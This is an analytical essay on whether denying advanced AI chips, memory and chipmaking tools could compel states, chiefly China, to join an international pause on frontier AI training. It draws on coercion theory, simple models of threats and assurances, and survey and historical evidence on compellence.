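# Sanctions relief and the use of chip denial to enforce an AI pause

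## Chip denial as a way to enforce an AI pause

Chip denial means withholding advanced AI chips, or the tools and parts for making them, from a state. The United States and several of its allies have used a form of it since 2022 to slow a rival, China. Some proposals for an international halt to training frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, would instead deny chips to states outside the halt until they joined. Whether this could work depends partly on how much a state can do without imported chips, and partly on what its government expects to happen if it gives in.

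### What a pause would forbid

Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it by running large amounts of data through it. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. (The H100 is an AI chip from 2022 that analysts now use as a unit, so a stock of "1,000 H100-equivalents" has the rated computing power of 1,000 H100s.) Research into better training methods would also be restricted, because a better method yields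 a more capable model for the same number of FLOP. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades.

A state may refuse to join the agreement for several reasons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A state outside the agreement can therefore overtake the leaders if it keeps training while they pause. Its government may also think the danger is exaggerated, suspect the members of training in secret, or object to foreign inspectors in its data centres. Offering chips will not address all of these concerns. For instance, a government that fears cheating by the members will want inspection rights of its own.

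### Why chips are a point of pressure

Very few firms can make an advanced AI chip, and nearly all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the American company Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest, and Huawei of China has a small share. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including non-AI chips, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker.

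The most expensive component of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory layers that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies supply almost all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts South Korea's SK Hynix at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18%. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has grown from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory in a year, but is only starting to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

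Chip factories depend on the companies that make their equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* names four other dominant suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States accounted for 41% of the equipment industry's value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24% each.

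No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China substantially without the countries that make memory and equipment, whose firms earn a lot of money in China. Using the supply chain to enforce a pause would therefore require a coalition of at least the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Its members would also need to act together to end denial, because an American promise to restore supplies is less credible if the Netherlands can still withhold machines or South Korea can still withhold memory.

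### Blocking, weakening and bargaining

A coalition can withhold chips for three purposes. It may want to make it impossible for the target to train a forbidden model. It may want to delay the target's training or limit it to smaller models. Or it may want to bargain, withholding chips until the target joins the pause.

Chip denial needs exit terms, the stated conditions under which it ends, only when it is used for bargaining. A perfect block would work even if the target government expected it to last forever, because it would not depend on what the government expected. Denial can also weaken a state without exit terms. New computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a state without access to the market falls further behind every quarter, whether or not it has been told how to regain access. A bargain, however, succeeds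 only if the target government decides to comply, and it has no reason to do so if it will be denied chips either way.

Blocking is the simplest of the three in concept, but it is very hard to achieve against a state that already has chips. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in AI work. If a training run gets half of that, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, one chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the proposed ceiling, would then take 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days. A thousand H100s could finish it in about 12 days. At 2025 prices of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford.

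Even if the coalition withheld all new chips, China would keep the ones it already has, which number far more than a thousand. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, the data centre could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours, and one a thousand times larger in under five months. Huawei's chips perform below their ratings because their software is less mature, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the smaller run would take less than a day and a half.

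Horinger is also only a small part of the stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. The smuggling estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is based on indictments and press investigations, scaled up to account for undetected cases, and the size of that adjustment is largely a guess. Even the lower end of the range would be enough for this argument.

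The target may also make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. This is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 510,000 of Huawei's chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Denying components therefore limits chip production, but only after a year or two, while stockpiles run down.

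Chipmaking tools are a tighter constraint, and China is further behind in making them. It has started to produce its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, as Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). China makes about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) found experts doubtful that China could build a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

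These comparisons with Nvidia and ASML come from a debate about an AI race, and they are less reassuring under a pause. A country with a twenty-fifth of its rival's chip output is losing a race, but once the rival has stopped training, that country needs only enough chips to pass the level at which the others stopped, and better training methods reduce the number it needs. Old chips also stay useful for longer when no newer models are pulling ahead. Nobody knows how much computing power dangerous models would take, so it is uncertain how long chip denial would delay them. American Action Forum judges that the present controls can slow China but not stop it, and cites the Western export controls of the Cold War, which delayed the transfer of technology without preventing it.

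Blocking is a more realistic aim against a state with few chips and no advanced factories, as is the case for most of the world. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Such a state could still break the ceiling with a small training run, but it could hardly push past the frontier if the coalition also stopped it from renting computing power abroad. Current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power this way.

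China is therefore the hard case, and most of the evidence about chip denial concerns it. Scher and colleagues propose that China and the United States lead the coalition together. If China stayed outside, denying it new chips would not be enough. The coalition would also need the Chinese government to declare the chips already in the country, let inspectors see them, and limit what Chinese factories make. Short of sabotage or war, only that government can do these things. Denial would then give way to bargaining, and access to foreign chips is a large part of what the coalition has to offer.

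Some observers think Beijing already treats the controls as negotiable. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China may be publicising its EUV prototypes partly to persuade Washington and its allies that the restrictions are futile and should be lifted. Another specialist Jo interviewed pointed to a domestic motive, the pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

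The target, for its part, would struggle to tell the three policies apart. A coalition that wants to weaken China indefinitely and a coalition that wants it to join a pause would both refuse to sell it chips this year, and the first would have good reason to claim that it only wants a pause.

### The vocabulary of coercion

Political scientists have terms for the parts of such a bargain, and a city that clamps illegally parked cars illustrates each one.

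*Deterrence* is the use of threats to keep someone from starting something. For example, a city might put up a sign warning drivers that cars parked there will be clamped. If the sign works, nobody parks there and the city doesn't have to clamp any cars.

*Compellence* is the use of threats or pressure to make someone do something, or stop something they are already doing. For example, a city clamps a car until the owner pays the fine.

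*Coercive assurance* is the promise, spoken or implied, that a target will not be punished if it complies. The owner of a clamped car pays the fee because she expects the clamp to be removed. If her neighbours had paid and their cars were still clamped a week later, she would refuse to pay and hire a locksmith to remove the clamp.

*Relief* means lifting or easing the pressure in return for compliance. In the owner's case, a city employee unlocks the clamp and takes it off.

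*Exit terms* set out in advance the conditions for relief, the steps involved, who judges compliance, and the guarantees. For a clamped car, a notice on the windscreen might give the sum due, the office that confirms payment, how many hours the city then has to release the car, and the refund if the city is late.

Threatening to cut off a state's chips if it starts large-scale training is deterrence, while cutting them off to make it stop training is compellence. Most of what a pause coalition would have to do with China is compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this kind of compellence needs a believable promise as much as a believable threat.

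### What the target has to believe

The central question is what a target must believe before giving way is its better choice. A simple model separates the beliefs that matter. Let *C* be the cost to the target of joining the pause: the training it gives up and the inspections it accepts, less whatever it gains from the fact that others have stopped too. Let *R* be the value to it of the chips it would get back. Let *p* be the probability, in the target's own estimate, that the chips will really arrive if it joins, and *q* the probability that it will obtain chips of the same value if it stays out, because the coalition splits, smugglers deliver or its own factories catch up. Joining is then the better choice when

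*pR* − *C* > *qR*, or equivalently (*p* − *q*)*R* > *C*.

Suppose the target values access to the chips at *R*, and expects to get them with probability *p* if it complies with the pause and *q* if it doesn't. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the offer is worth 70% of *R* to the target. If it comes to suspect that the coalition would find a reason to keep withholding the chips, and *p* falls to 0.3, the same offer is worth 10% of *R*. Tighter denial can make the offer more valuable by raising *R* or lowering *q*, but it doesn't raise *p*. If *p* is no higher than *q*, the offer can't outweigh any cost of complying, however many chips the coalition withholds.

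*q* tends to shift against the coalition over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China during the year before April 2026, after tighter American controls had interrupted Nvidia's official sales. The pause itself also limits *R*. Its members may keep large numbers of chips only in monitored facilities and may not use them to train frontier models, so a state that joins regains less than the free trade in chips it had before.

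## Theory: why a coercive threat needs a believable promise

### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished taking something from an opponent from making them hand it over. Brute force overcomes the opponent's strength, as when an army storms a town. Coercion influences the opponent's choices by threatening a harm they can avoid by giving way.

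Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the opponent. Schelling illustrated this with unarmed combat. A fighter can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail the fighter needs a "come-along" hold, which hurts only while the man resists. If the hold hurt just as much when he complied, he would have no reason to walk.

Blocking every forbidden training run would be brute force in this sense. A pause in China would depend on its government's cooperation, so chip denial would have to work as coercion there.

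The same act can be coercion at one level and brute force at another. The German bombs that fell on London in 1940 pressured ordinary people to flee, but a few casualties were not going to change the government's decisions. Schelling wrote that for Churchill the bombs were a source of inefficiency that made people late for work. Chip denial works the other way round. It puts pressure on the Chinese government, which decides whether to join a pause, but is just an obstacle to a Chinese company that cannot buy chips, whatever its managers think of a pause.

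Targets of ordinary sanctions can also struggle to tell whether they face coercion or brute force. The political scientist Reid Pauly observes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025) that the state imposing sanctions may intend to lift them once the target complies, or may only want to do damage. Coercers sometimes confuse the two themselves. Biddle found in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that a draft of American military doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

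### Why compellence makes the promise harder

Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances", because the purpose of a threat is to give somebody a choice. A guard who threatens to shoot a stranger for taking one more step also implicitly promises not to shoot if the stranger stops. If the guard intends to shoot anyway, the stranger gains nothing by stopping.

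In deterrence the target can watch the coercer keep this promise, since the guard does not fire on any day that the stranger stays back. In compellence the target has to comply before it can see whether the coercer will keep its word. An army that orders its enemy to withdraw a mile is promising not to shoot after the withdrawal and not to demand a second mile, but the enemy can test those promises only by giving up the ground. Schelling thought such promises were hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long history of keeping one's word.

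Compellence also requires the coercer to start applying pressure and then stop. The target may not take the pressure seriously until it begins, and it gains nothing by complying unless the coercer can end or reverse that pressure. Pauly contrasts military and economic pressure. A state that has threatened an air strike can keep its promise by doing nothing, whereas a state that has imposed sanctions may have to do a lot to remove them. Chip denial resembles sanctions because the coalition's governments would have to change their rules and issue licences before any chips could be shipped.

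A pause also creates a timing problem, because the target wants relief soon but must refrain from training for as long as the pause lasts, perhaps for decades. Schelling argued that when compliance takes a long time, the coercer needs a guarantee, a hostage, or pressure it can resume. A coalition can resume chip denial, at least for chips it has not yet delivered. But the target knows that the coalition could do so even without a violation.

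Schelling warned that starting a coercive campaign gives the coercer both the opportunity and the temptation to reconsider its aims. A coalition that first demanded an end to large training runs might add demands about trade or human rights once the pressure began to work.

Giving in to compellence is also more visible than giving in to deterrence. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from attacking Taiwan, but the Soviet Union could not plausibly claim in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Visible submission makes a target less willing to comply, and Schelling saw a case for stating some demands privately or vaguely to reduce the embarrassment. That advice conflicts with publishing precise exit terms. There would be less need for private or vague demands if the pause also bound the coalition's own members, because the target's government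 could present joining as a mutual agreement.

Withholding supplies can work when these difficulties are small. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and France intended to annex it. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended on them completely, and Schelling reported that the threat worked. Truman had two advantages that a chip coalition facing China would lack. He demanded a single act that anyone could observe, and he was dealing with an ally whose army he had been supplying, so the French had little reason to suspect that he would keep withholding supplies after they left.

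### The target's calculation

The calculation given earlier for chips regained can be restated in terms of harm avoided, with *p* and *q* now standing for chances of harm. Let *h* be the harm that denial does to the target, *p* the chance that the target suffers it after refusing, *q* the chance that it suffers it after complying, and *c* the cost of complying. All four are again the target government's own estimates. If the government refuses, it expects to lose *ph*. If it complies, it expects to lose *c* + *qh*. It therefore complies when

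(*p* − *q*)*h* > *c*.

Suppose that *h* is 100 and *c* is 40. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.4, complying spares the target an expected harm of 50 at a cost of 40, so it complies. To strengthen the threat, the coalition then recruits more suppliers and passes laws that make denial difficult to lift, and *p* rises to 1.0. But the new members have their own disputes with the target, and the laws would be slow to repeal, so *q* rises to 0.65. Complying now spares the target only 35, which is less than the cost of 40, so it refuses.

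With these values of *h* and *c*, no threat works once *q* reaches 0.6, even if punishment for refusing is certain, and no promise works if *p* is 0.4 or less. A coalition that already has *p* at 0.9 can raise it by at most 0.1, while *q* can still rise much further.

A heavier punishment can compensate for a doubtful promise. If *h* were 200, complying would still spare the target 70 after the change, so it would comply. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues that targets accept a greater risk of punishment after compliance when the threatened punishment is more severe. Its introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives the example of Iran, which scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 after the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Iran's concessions were only partial. A chip coalition has less room to raise *h* than an army does, because once it has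 stopped all sales of chips, tools and parts, any further pressure has to come from something other than chip denial.

So far the calculation assumes that relief, if it comes, is complete. In practice the coalition might lift its ban while suppliers remained wary of the target's orders, or license chips without the software and servicing that make them useful. Let *u* be the share of the promised relief that the target can actually use. Relief comes with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected harm after complying becomes

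*h*[1 − *u*(1 − *q*)].

With *p* at 0.9, *q* at 0.2 and *u* at 0.5, this harm is 60. With the cost of 40 added, the target loses 100 by complying and 90 by refusing, so it refuses. If all the relief is usable, the harm falls to 20 and the target complies. The table shows the four cases, with *h* at 100 and *c* at 40 throughout.

| Offer | *p* | *q* | *u* | Loss from refusing | Loss from complying | Target's choice |
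|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat and promise | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 90 | 80 | Complies |
| Harder threat, weaker promise | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1 | 100 | 105 | Refuses |
| Firmer promise, half the relief usable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 90 | 100 | Refuses |
| Firmer promise, all the relief usable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 90 | 60 | Complies |

In the third case, sincerity alone would not make complying the better choice. If *q* fell to zero and *u* stayed at 0.5, the target would lose 90 whether it complied or refused. At a *q* of 0.2, complying is better only if more than 62.5% of the relief is usable.

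The numbers are invented, and no outsider could measure a government's real estimates this precisely. The calculation also treats the target as a single decision-maker, although the officials who would lose by joining may not be the ones who want the chips. The calculation is most useful for checking whether a change in policy widens or narrows the gap between *p* and *q*.

### Why strong states struggle to make the promise

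Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more believable but can make its assurances less so. A strong state can carry out a threat with acceptable losses. For the same reason, it can threaten again after the target has complied, so the target may take the present demand as the first of several. They conclude that the net effect of power on coercion is indeterminate, and that it is difficult to identify in advance the point at which more power starts to make coercion less effective.

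A chip coalition would have some reason to keep a promise to lift chip denial, since its firms lose sales for as long as denial lasts. But if its governments see the target as a rival, they may value the target's weakness more than the lost sales, which would leave them less reason to keep the promise.

Cebul and colleagues think that a strong state can make its promises more believable with a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping its bargains and not adding demands afterwards. A state with this reputation has something to lose by cheating, because it may want to coerce others later. The reputation is also evidence that the state's aims are limited. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then tied Germany into treaties to calm its neighbours. They argue that a reputation for restraint, unlike a reduction in power, need not weaken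 the threat, and their survey experiment found that it made a coercer's promises more believable. But reputations fade, and some attach to leaders more than to states, so a reputation might not last through a pause of decades, which would outlive most of the governments that signed it.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, puts more weight on the target's own reputation. A state that gives in may look like an easy victim and so invite further demands, a loss that is part of *c* in the calculation. The coercer could offset this loss by asking for less or by offering a side payment. But Sechser argues that military strength makes coercers more likely to underestimate what their targets lose by appeasing them, so strong states tend to offer too little.

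He illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border, to protect Leningrad from a German attack. The Finns refused, fought for more than three months and ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* (2018) uses the same crisis to show a second effect of strength. A coercer that expects to win a war has less to fear from a refusal, so it demands more, and larger demands are more likely to fail. The model also implies, against the usual view, that coercion succeeds more often when the coercer believes the target is resolute, because it then moderates its demands.

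Other scholars dispute the part about reputation. Cebul and colleagues explain refusal more simply, arguing that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it keeps what it has for as long as it can. Treisman (2004) points out that resistance uses up resources a state may need to deter its next challenger, so even a resolute state may sensibly appease. The evidence in Sechser (2018), *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, fits a middle position, in which states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges.

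The disagreement affects which exit terms would work. If a target worries mainly about looking weak, the coalition can help by paying it something or by letting it describe the deal as an exchange. If the target expects new demands whatever it does, a payment won't solve the problem, and the coalition has to limit its own ability to make them.

Pauly argues that building a threat can itself damage the promise, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. One reason is that the coercer may be insincere, and preparations for coercion often look the same as preparations for an attack. A coercer may also see a benefit in punishing a target that has already complied. In 1975, after Cambodia released the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger still pressed for air strikes as a lesson to others.

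Even a sincere coercer may attach several demands to one punishment. The target can then concede on one issue and still be punished over the others. Schelling ran into this problem when he tried to control his children by vaguely threatening to get angry, and one of them pointed out that he was already angry. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own punishment, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. A pause coalition following this advice would keep the chip restrictions it uses to enforce the pause separate from those it imposes over military technology or human rights.

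A target may also doubt that the coercer can restrain its allies. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and agreed to let it withdraw. Native warriors allied to France, who had fought for plunder and felt cheated of it by the terms, attacked the retreating column. Pauly uses the episode to show how a coercer can lose control of its coalition. Partners that want less than the leading state will usually accept a settlement, but those that want more may keep punishing the target.

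Chip supply is especially exposed to this problem because the countries in the chain make different things. Suppose relief requires action by five governments, and the target thinks each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which puts *q* at 0.41. If the target thinks each is only 80% reliable, *q* rises to 0.67, high enough to defeat any threat in the earlier example. Real governments would consult one another and often move together, so *q* would probably be lower than these figures. Even so, each indispensable member the coalition recruits to tighten denial is another government the target has to trust.

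Finally, complying may itself change the coercer's mind. A state that joins a pause has to declare its data centres and chips, including any it smuggled in. If the declaration reveals more than the coalition expected, members may decide that they demanded too little or that the target cannot be trusted. Pauly suggests that coercers reduce the target's fear of this by showing it beforehand what they already know, so that they learn little from an honest declaration.

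### When a threat may be enough

Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), built a formal model of when states use threats and when they use promises, or assurances. They found threats widely useful, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better settlement within that range. In their model, assurances are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise fight.

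For example, two states might be dividing something worth 100. Each expects to gain 50 from a war and lose 10 fighting it, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. One side can use a threat to push for 55 rather than 50, and the other may accept the remaining 45 without any special promise.

In the model, this fails in two situations. The states may value a compromise too little, as when half of the disputed thing is worth much less than half as much as the whole. Or power may be shifting, so that a concession now leaves one side less able to resist later. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications. Kydd and McManus use that crisis as one of their cases and discuss both false and sincere assurances.

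Kydd and McManus use "assurance" more narrowly than Schelling did when he claimed that every threat needs one, so their conclusion need not contradict his. Schelling included the target's unspoken expectation that it will be safe if it complies. Kydd and McManus study assurances that a leader chooses to give, and in their model a leader who breaks a public assurance is penalized politically at home. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this penalty is a dependable signal. A state can do without an explicit assurance when its target already expects the coercion to stop once it complies.

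A pause could meet both conditions under which Kydd and McManus consider assurances necessary. A state that joins stops training and puts its chips under supervision, while the coalition keeps the factories, so the state may be in a weaker position if the terms later change. Half a pause may also be worth much less than half of a whole one, because one large state that keeps training can defeat the purpose. These conditions apply most strongly to China. A country with few chips and no plans to train large models gives up little by joining. If its *c* were 5 rather than 40, a gap of 0.1 between *p* and *q* would bring it to the point of complying.

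### Weak threats as a rival explanation

Coercion might fail mainly because targets doubt the threat. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain made a version of this case in *Cheap Threats* (2016), arguing that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force so easy for the United States to use that threatening it no longer shows determination. In her data, American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards.

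In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser found the comparison between Cold War and later success rates fragile. It rests on 19 cases, 11 from the Cold War and 8 from later. He questioned three of the Cold War successes, including a supposed nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. If those three are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later one.

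The recount weakens Chamberlain's explanation but not the broader objection. Sechser himself thinks that some American threats failed because the limits of American resolve were too clear. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi knew how far the United States was prepared to go. No promise could have made up for that if Qaddafi expected defiance to hurt him less than meeting the demands themselves would.

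Coercion may also fail because the demands are excessive. Haun (2015), in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, argues that policymakers often make demands that don't match their threats. A government will not surrender its existence to avoid a lesser punishment, however firmly the coercer promises to stop. According to a count cited by Pauly, stronger states have achieved their compellent aims only 36% of the time, but a failure rate cannot show which explanation is right, because a low *p*, a high *q* and a high *c* all lead to refusal.

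Chip denial probably suffers from weak threats as well as weak promises. A target already under denial knows the coalition isn't bluffing, but it may well doubt that denial will last, keep out smuggled chips, or hold back domestic production. If these doubts lower *p* to 0.5 while *q* is 0.4, complying spares the target only 10. Either raising *p* to 0.9 or lowering *q* to zero would increase that to 50.

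Some ways of strengthening chip denial do little to weaken the promise of relief. Catching smugglers, for example, makes refusal worse for the target without committing anyone to permanent restrictions. But a law that forbids future sales whatever the target does would raise *q* along with *p*. The assurance dilemma is therefore a reason to choose carefully how to strengthen a threat, though a coalition would still have to fix a leaky embargo.

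### When the target expects punishment either way

A target that sees no way out may carry on as before, or it may escalate. Schelling noted this danger in his discussion of surprise attack. A state that believes its enemy will attack anyway has more reason to do what the enemy wanted to deter, and to do it sooner.

Cebul and colleagues cite two historical studies that fit this pattern. In Scott Wolford's account of early 1917, German leaders had come to see American entry into the First World War as largely inevitable. They resumed submarine attacks on American ships, which helped bring the United States into the war. In his study of the Korean War, Thomas Christensen finds that Mao took the American advance across the 38th parallel in October 1950 as proof of aggressive intent. He dismissed later American promises of restraint and concluded that war with the United States was coming.

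Suppose that the target has a third option, which is to escalate by spending 20 on a crash programme of chipmaking, smuggling and training that reduces the harm of denial from 100 to 70. Under the harder threat, with *p* at 1.0 and *q* at 0.65, complying costs the target 105, refusing costs 100 and the crash programme costs 90, so it chooses the crash programme. If *q* were 0.2, complying would cost 60 and would be the best option.

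In a dispute over a pause, such a programme would include the training that the coalition wants to stop. The target would also have reason to use the chips it already had quickly, before inspectors arrived or the coalition turned to sabotage, and a more capable model might give it something to bargain with later.

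## Experiments and statistics on threats and assurances

Researchers have tested the theory of threats and promises with survey experiments and with statistics on past disputes. In the experiments, they change the facts of an imagined dispute and measure how people's beliefs change. The statistics show what real governments did, but seldom what those governments expected. The studies below concern military threats and ordinary economic sanctions. There are no statistics on offers to end chip denial in return for a pause, because no coalition has yet made one.

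### A survey experiment

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. They had registered their predictions beforehand. Each respondent played a foreign policy adviser to the American president in 2025. In the scenario, China's president demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited group that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. He threatens that if the United States refuses, Chinese forces will harass American patrols, and perhaps fight them, to push them out of nearby international waters. He adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

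The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. All respondents read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another disputed island chain, the Paracels. Some read that China had kept to the deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

Respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge the American military presence later even if the United States gave in. Both answers were on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Respondents also chose what the United States should do from four options, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

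The table gives the average effect of each change, in steps on these scales. Belief in the promise is the second question scored in reverse. The lower two rows come from Cebul and colleagues' appendix, which repeats the analysis for the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had at least a college degree, the group most similar to policymakers. "Unclear" marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

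| Change in the story | Respondents | Belief in the threat | Belief in the promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | All | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | All | −0.01 (unclear) | +0.34 | −0.29 |
| China is the stronger side | Over 40 with a degree | +0.39 | −0.27 (unclear) | −0.16 (unclear) |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | Over 40 with a degree | +0.16 (unclear) | +0.49 | −0.39 |

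Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable, as the theory predicts. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so respondents were more willing to give in to a stronger China. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that this record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

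The first two questions correspond to *p* and *q* in the previous section, the chances of harm after refusing and after complying. If each step on the scale is worth 25 percentage points, greater power raised *p* by about 10 points and *q* by about 4.5, widening the gap between them by 5 to 6 points. The record of restraint lowered *q* by about 8.5 points and hardly changed *p*, so it widened the gap by about 8. The record of restraint should therefore have reduced resistance more than greater power did, and it did, by roughly the expected proportion. The match may be partly luck, since there are only two changes to compare and a stronger China would also do more harm in a fight.

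Greater power might not have helped China if respondents had already believed its threat. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry it out, so that belief had plenty of room to grow. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already believable, more power may do little to strengthen it but still make the promise less believable. A state already under chip denial is closer to believing the threat than the respondents were.

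The effects are modest. China's record with Vietnam accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how willing respondents were to resist. The finding that power undermined the promise is also the least secure of the main results. With a strict correction for multiple tests, it narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold in the simple comparison, but meets it once the analysis accounts for respondents' age, party and other characteristics. Cebul and colleagues argue that the correction is unnecessary because they registered their tests in advance.

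The wording of the story may also have exaggerated the effect of past restraint. Respondents who read that China had pressed Vietnam also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise. Some may have repeated that judgement rather than drawing their own conclusion from China's behaviour.

### From citizens to governments

Cebul and colleagues accept that a sample of policymakers would be better, but argue that ordinary citizens are a harder test of their theory. Other research finds that elites are more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves, so citizens may focus on the immediate threat and neglect what happens after they comply. If even citizens respond to the promise, Cebul and colleagues expect officials to respond in the same direction, though perhaps not to the same degree.

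The results for graduates over 40 give this argument some support. After controlling for other characteristics, past restraint had about a 25% larger effect on their belief in the promise than in the full sample, and about a 50% larger effect on their willingness to resist. Greater power did not clearly make them more willing to give in, perhaps because they worried more about what a strong China would demand next. But the group is small, so the unclear result may just reflect a wider margin of error, and most of its members have never advised a president.

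The experiment shows that people with no stake in a dispute can draw the inferences the theory requires, but it cannot show how a government decides when its officials disagree, have secret intelligence, and may lose their jobs if they appear weak. The respondents were also Americans imagining Chinese pressure, and a Chinese official assessing an American promise would have different memories and suspicions.

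The survey also tested only a promise that China could keep by doing nothing. It did not test whether respondents would trust a promise that requires action, such as licensing chip sales, or how they would react if only part of the relief proved usable.

### How often military threats succeed

Studies of real disputes avoid the problem of imaginary stakes. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 (41%). Those 87 exclude cases in which the challenger achieved its demand only by brute force, as when the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

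The success rate varied with the characteristics of the challenger, the state making the threat:

| Characteristic of the challenger | Full compliance when present | Full compliance when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 6 of 33 (18%) | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Mobilised troops or displayed force | 81 of 162 (50%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
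| Was a democracy | 26 of 65 (40%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |

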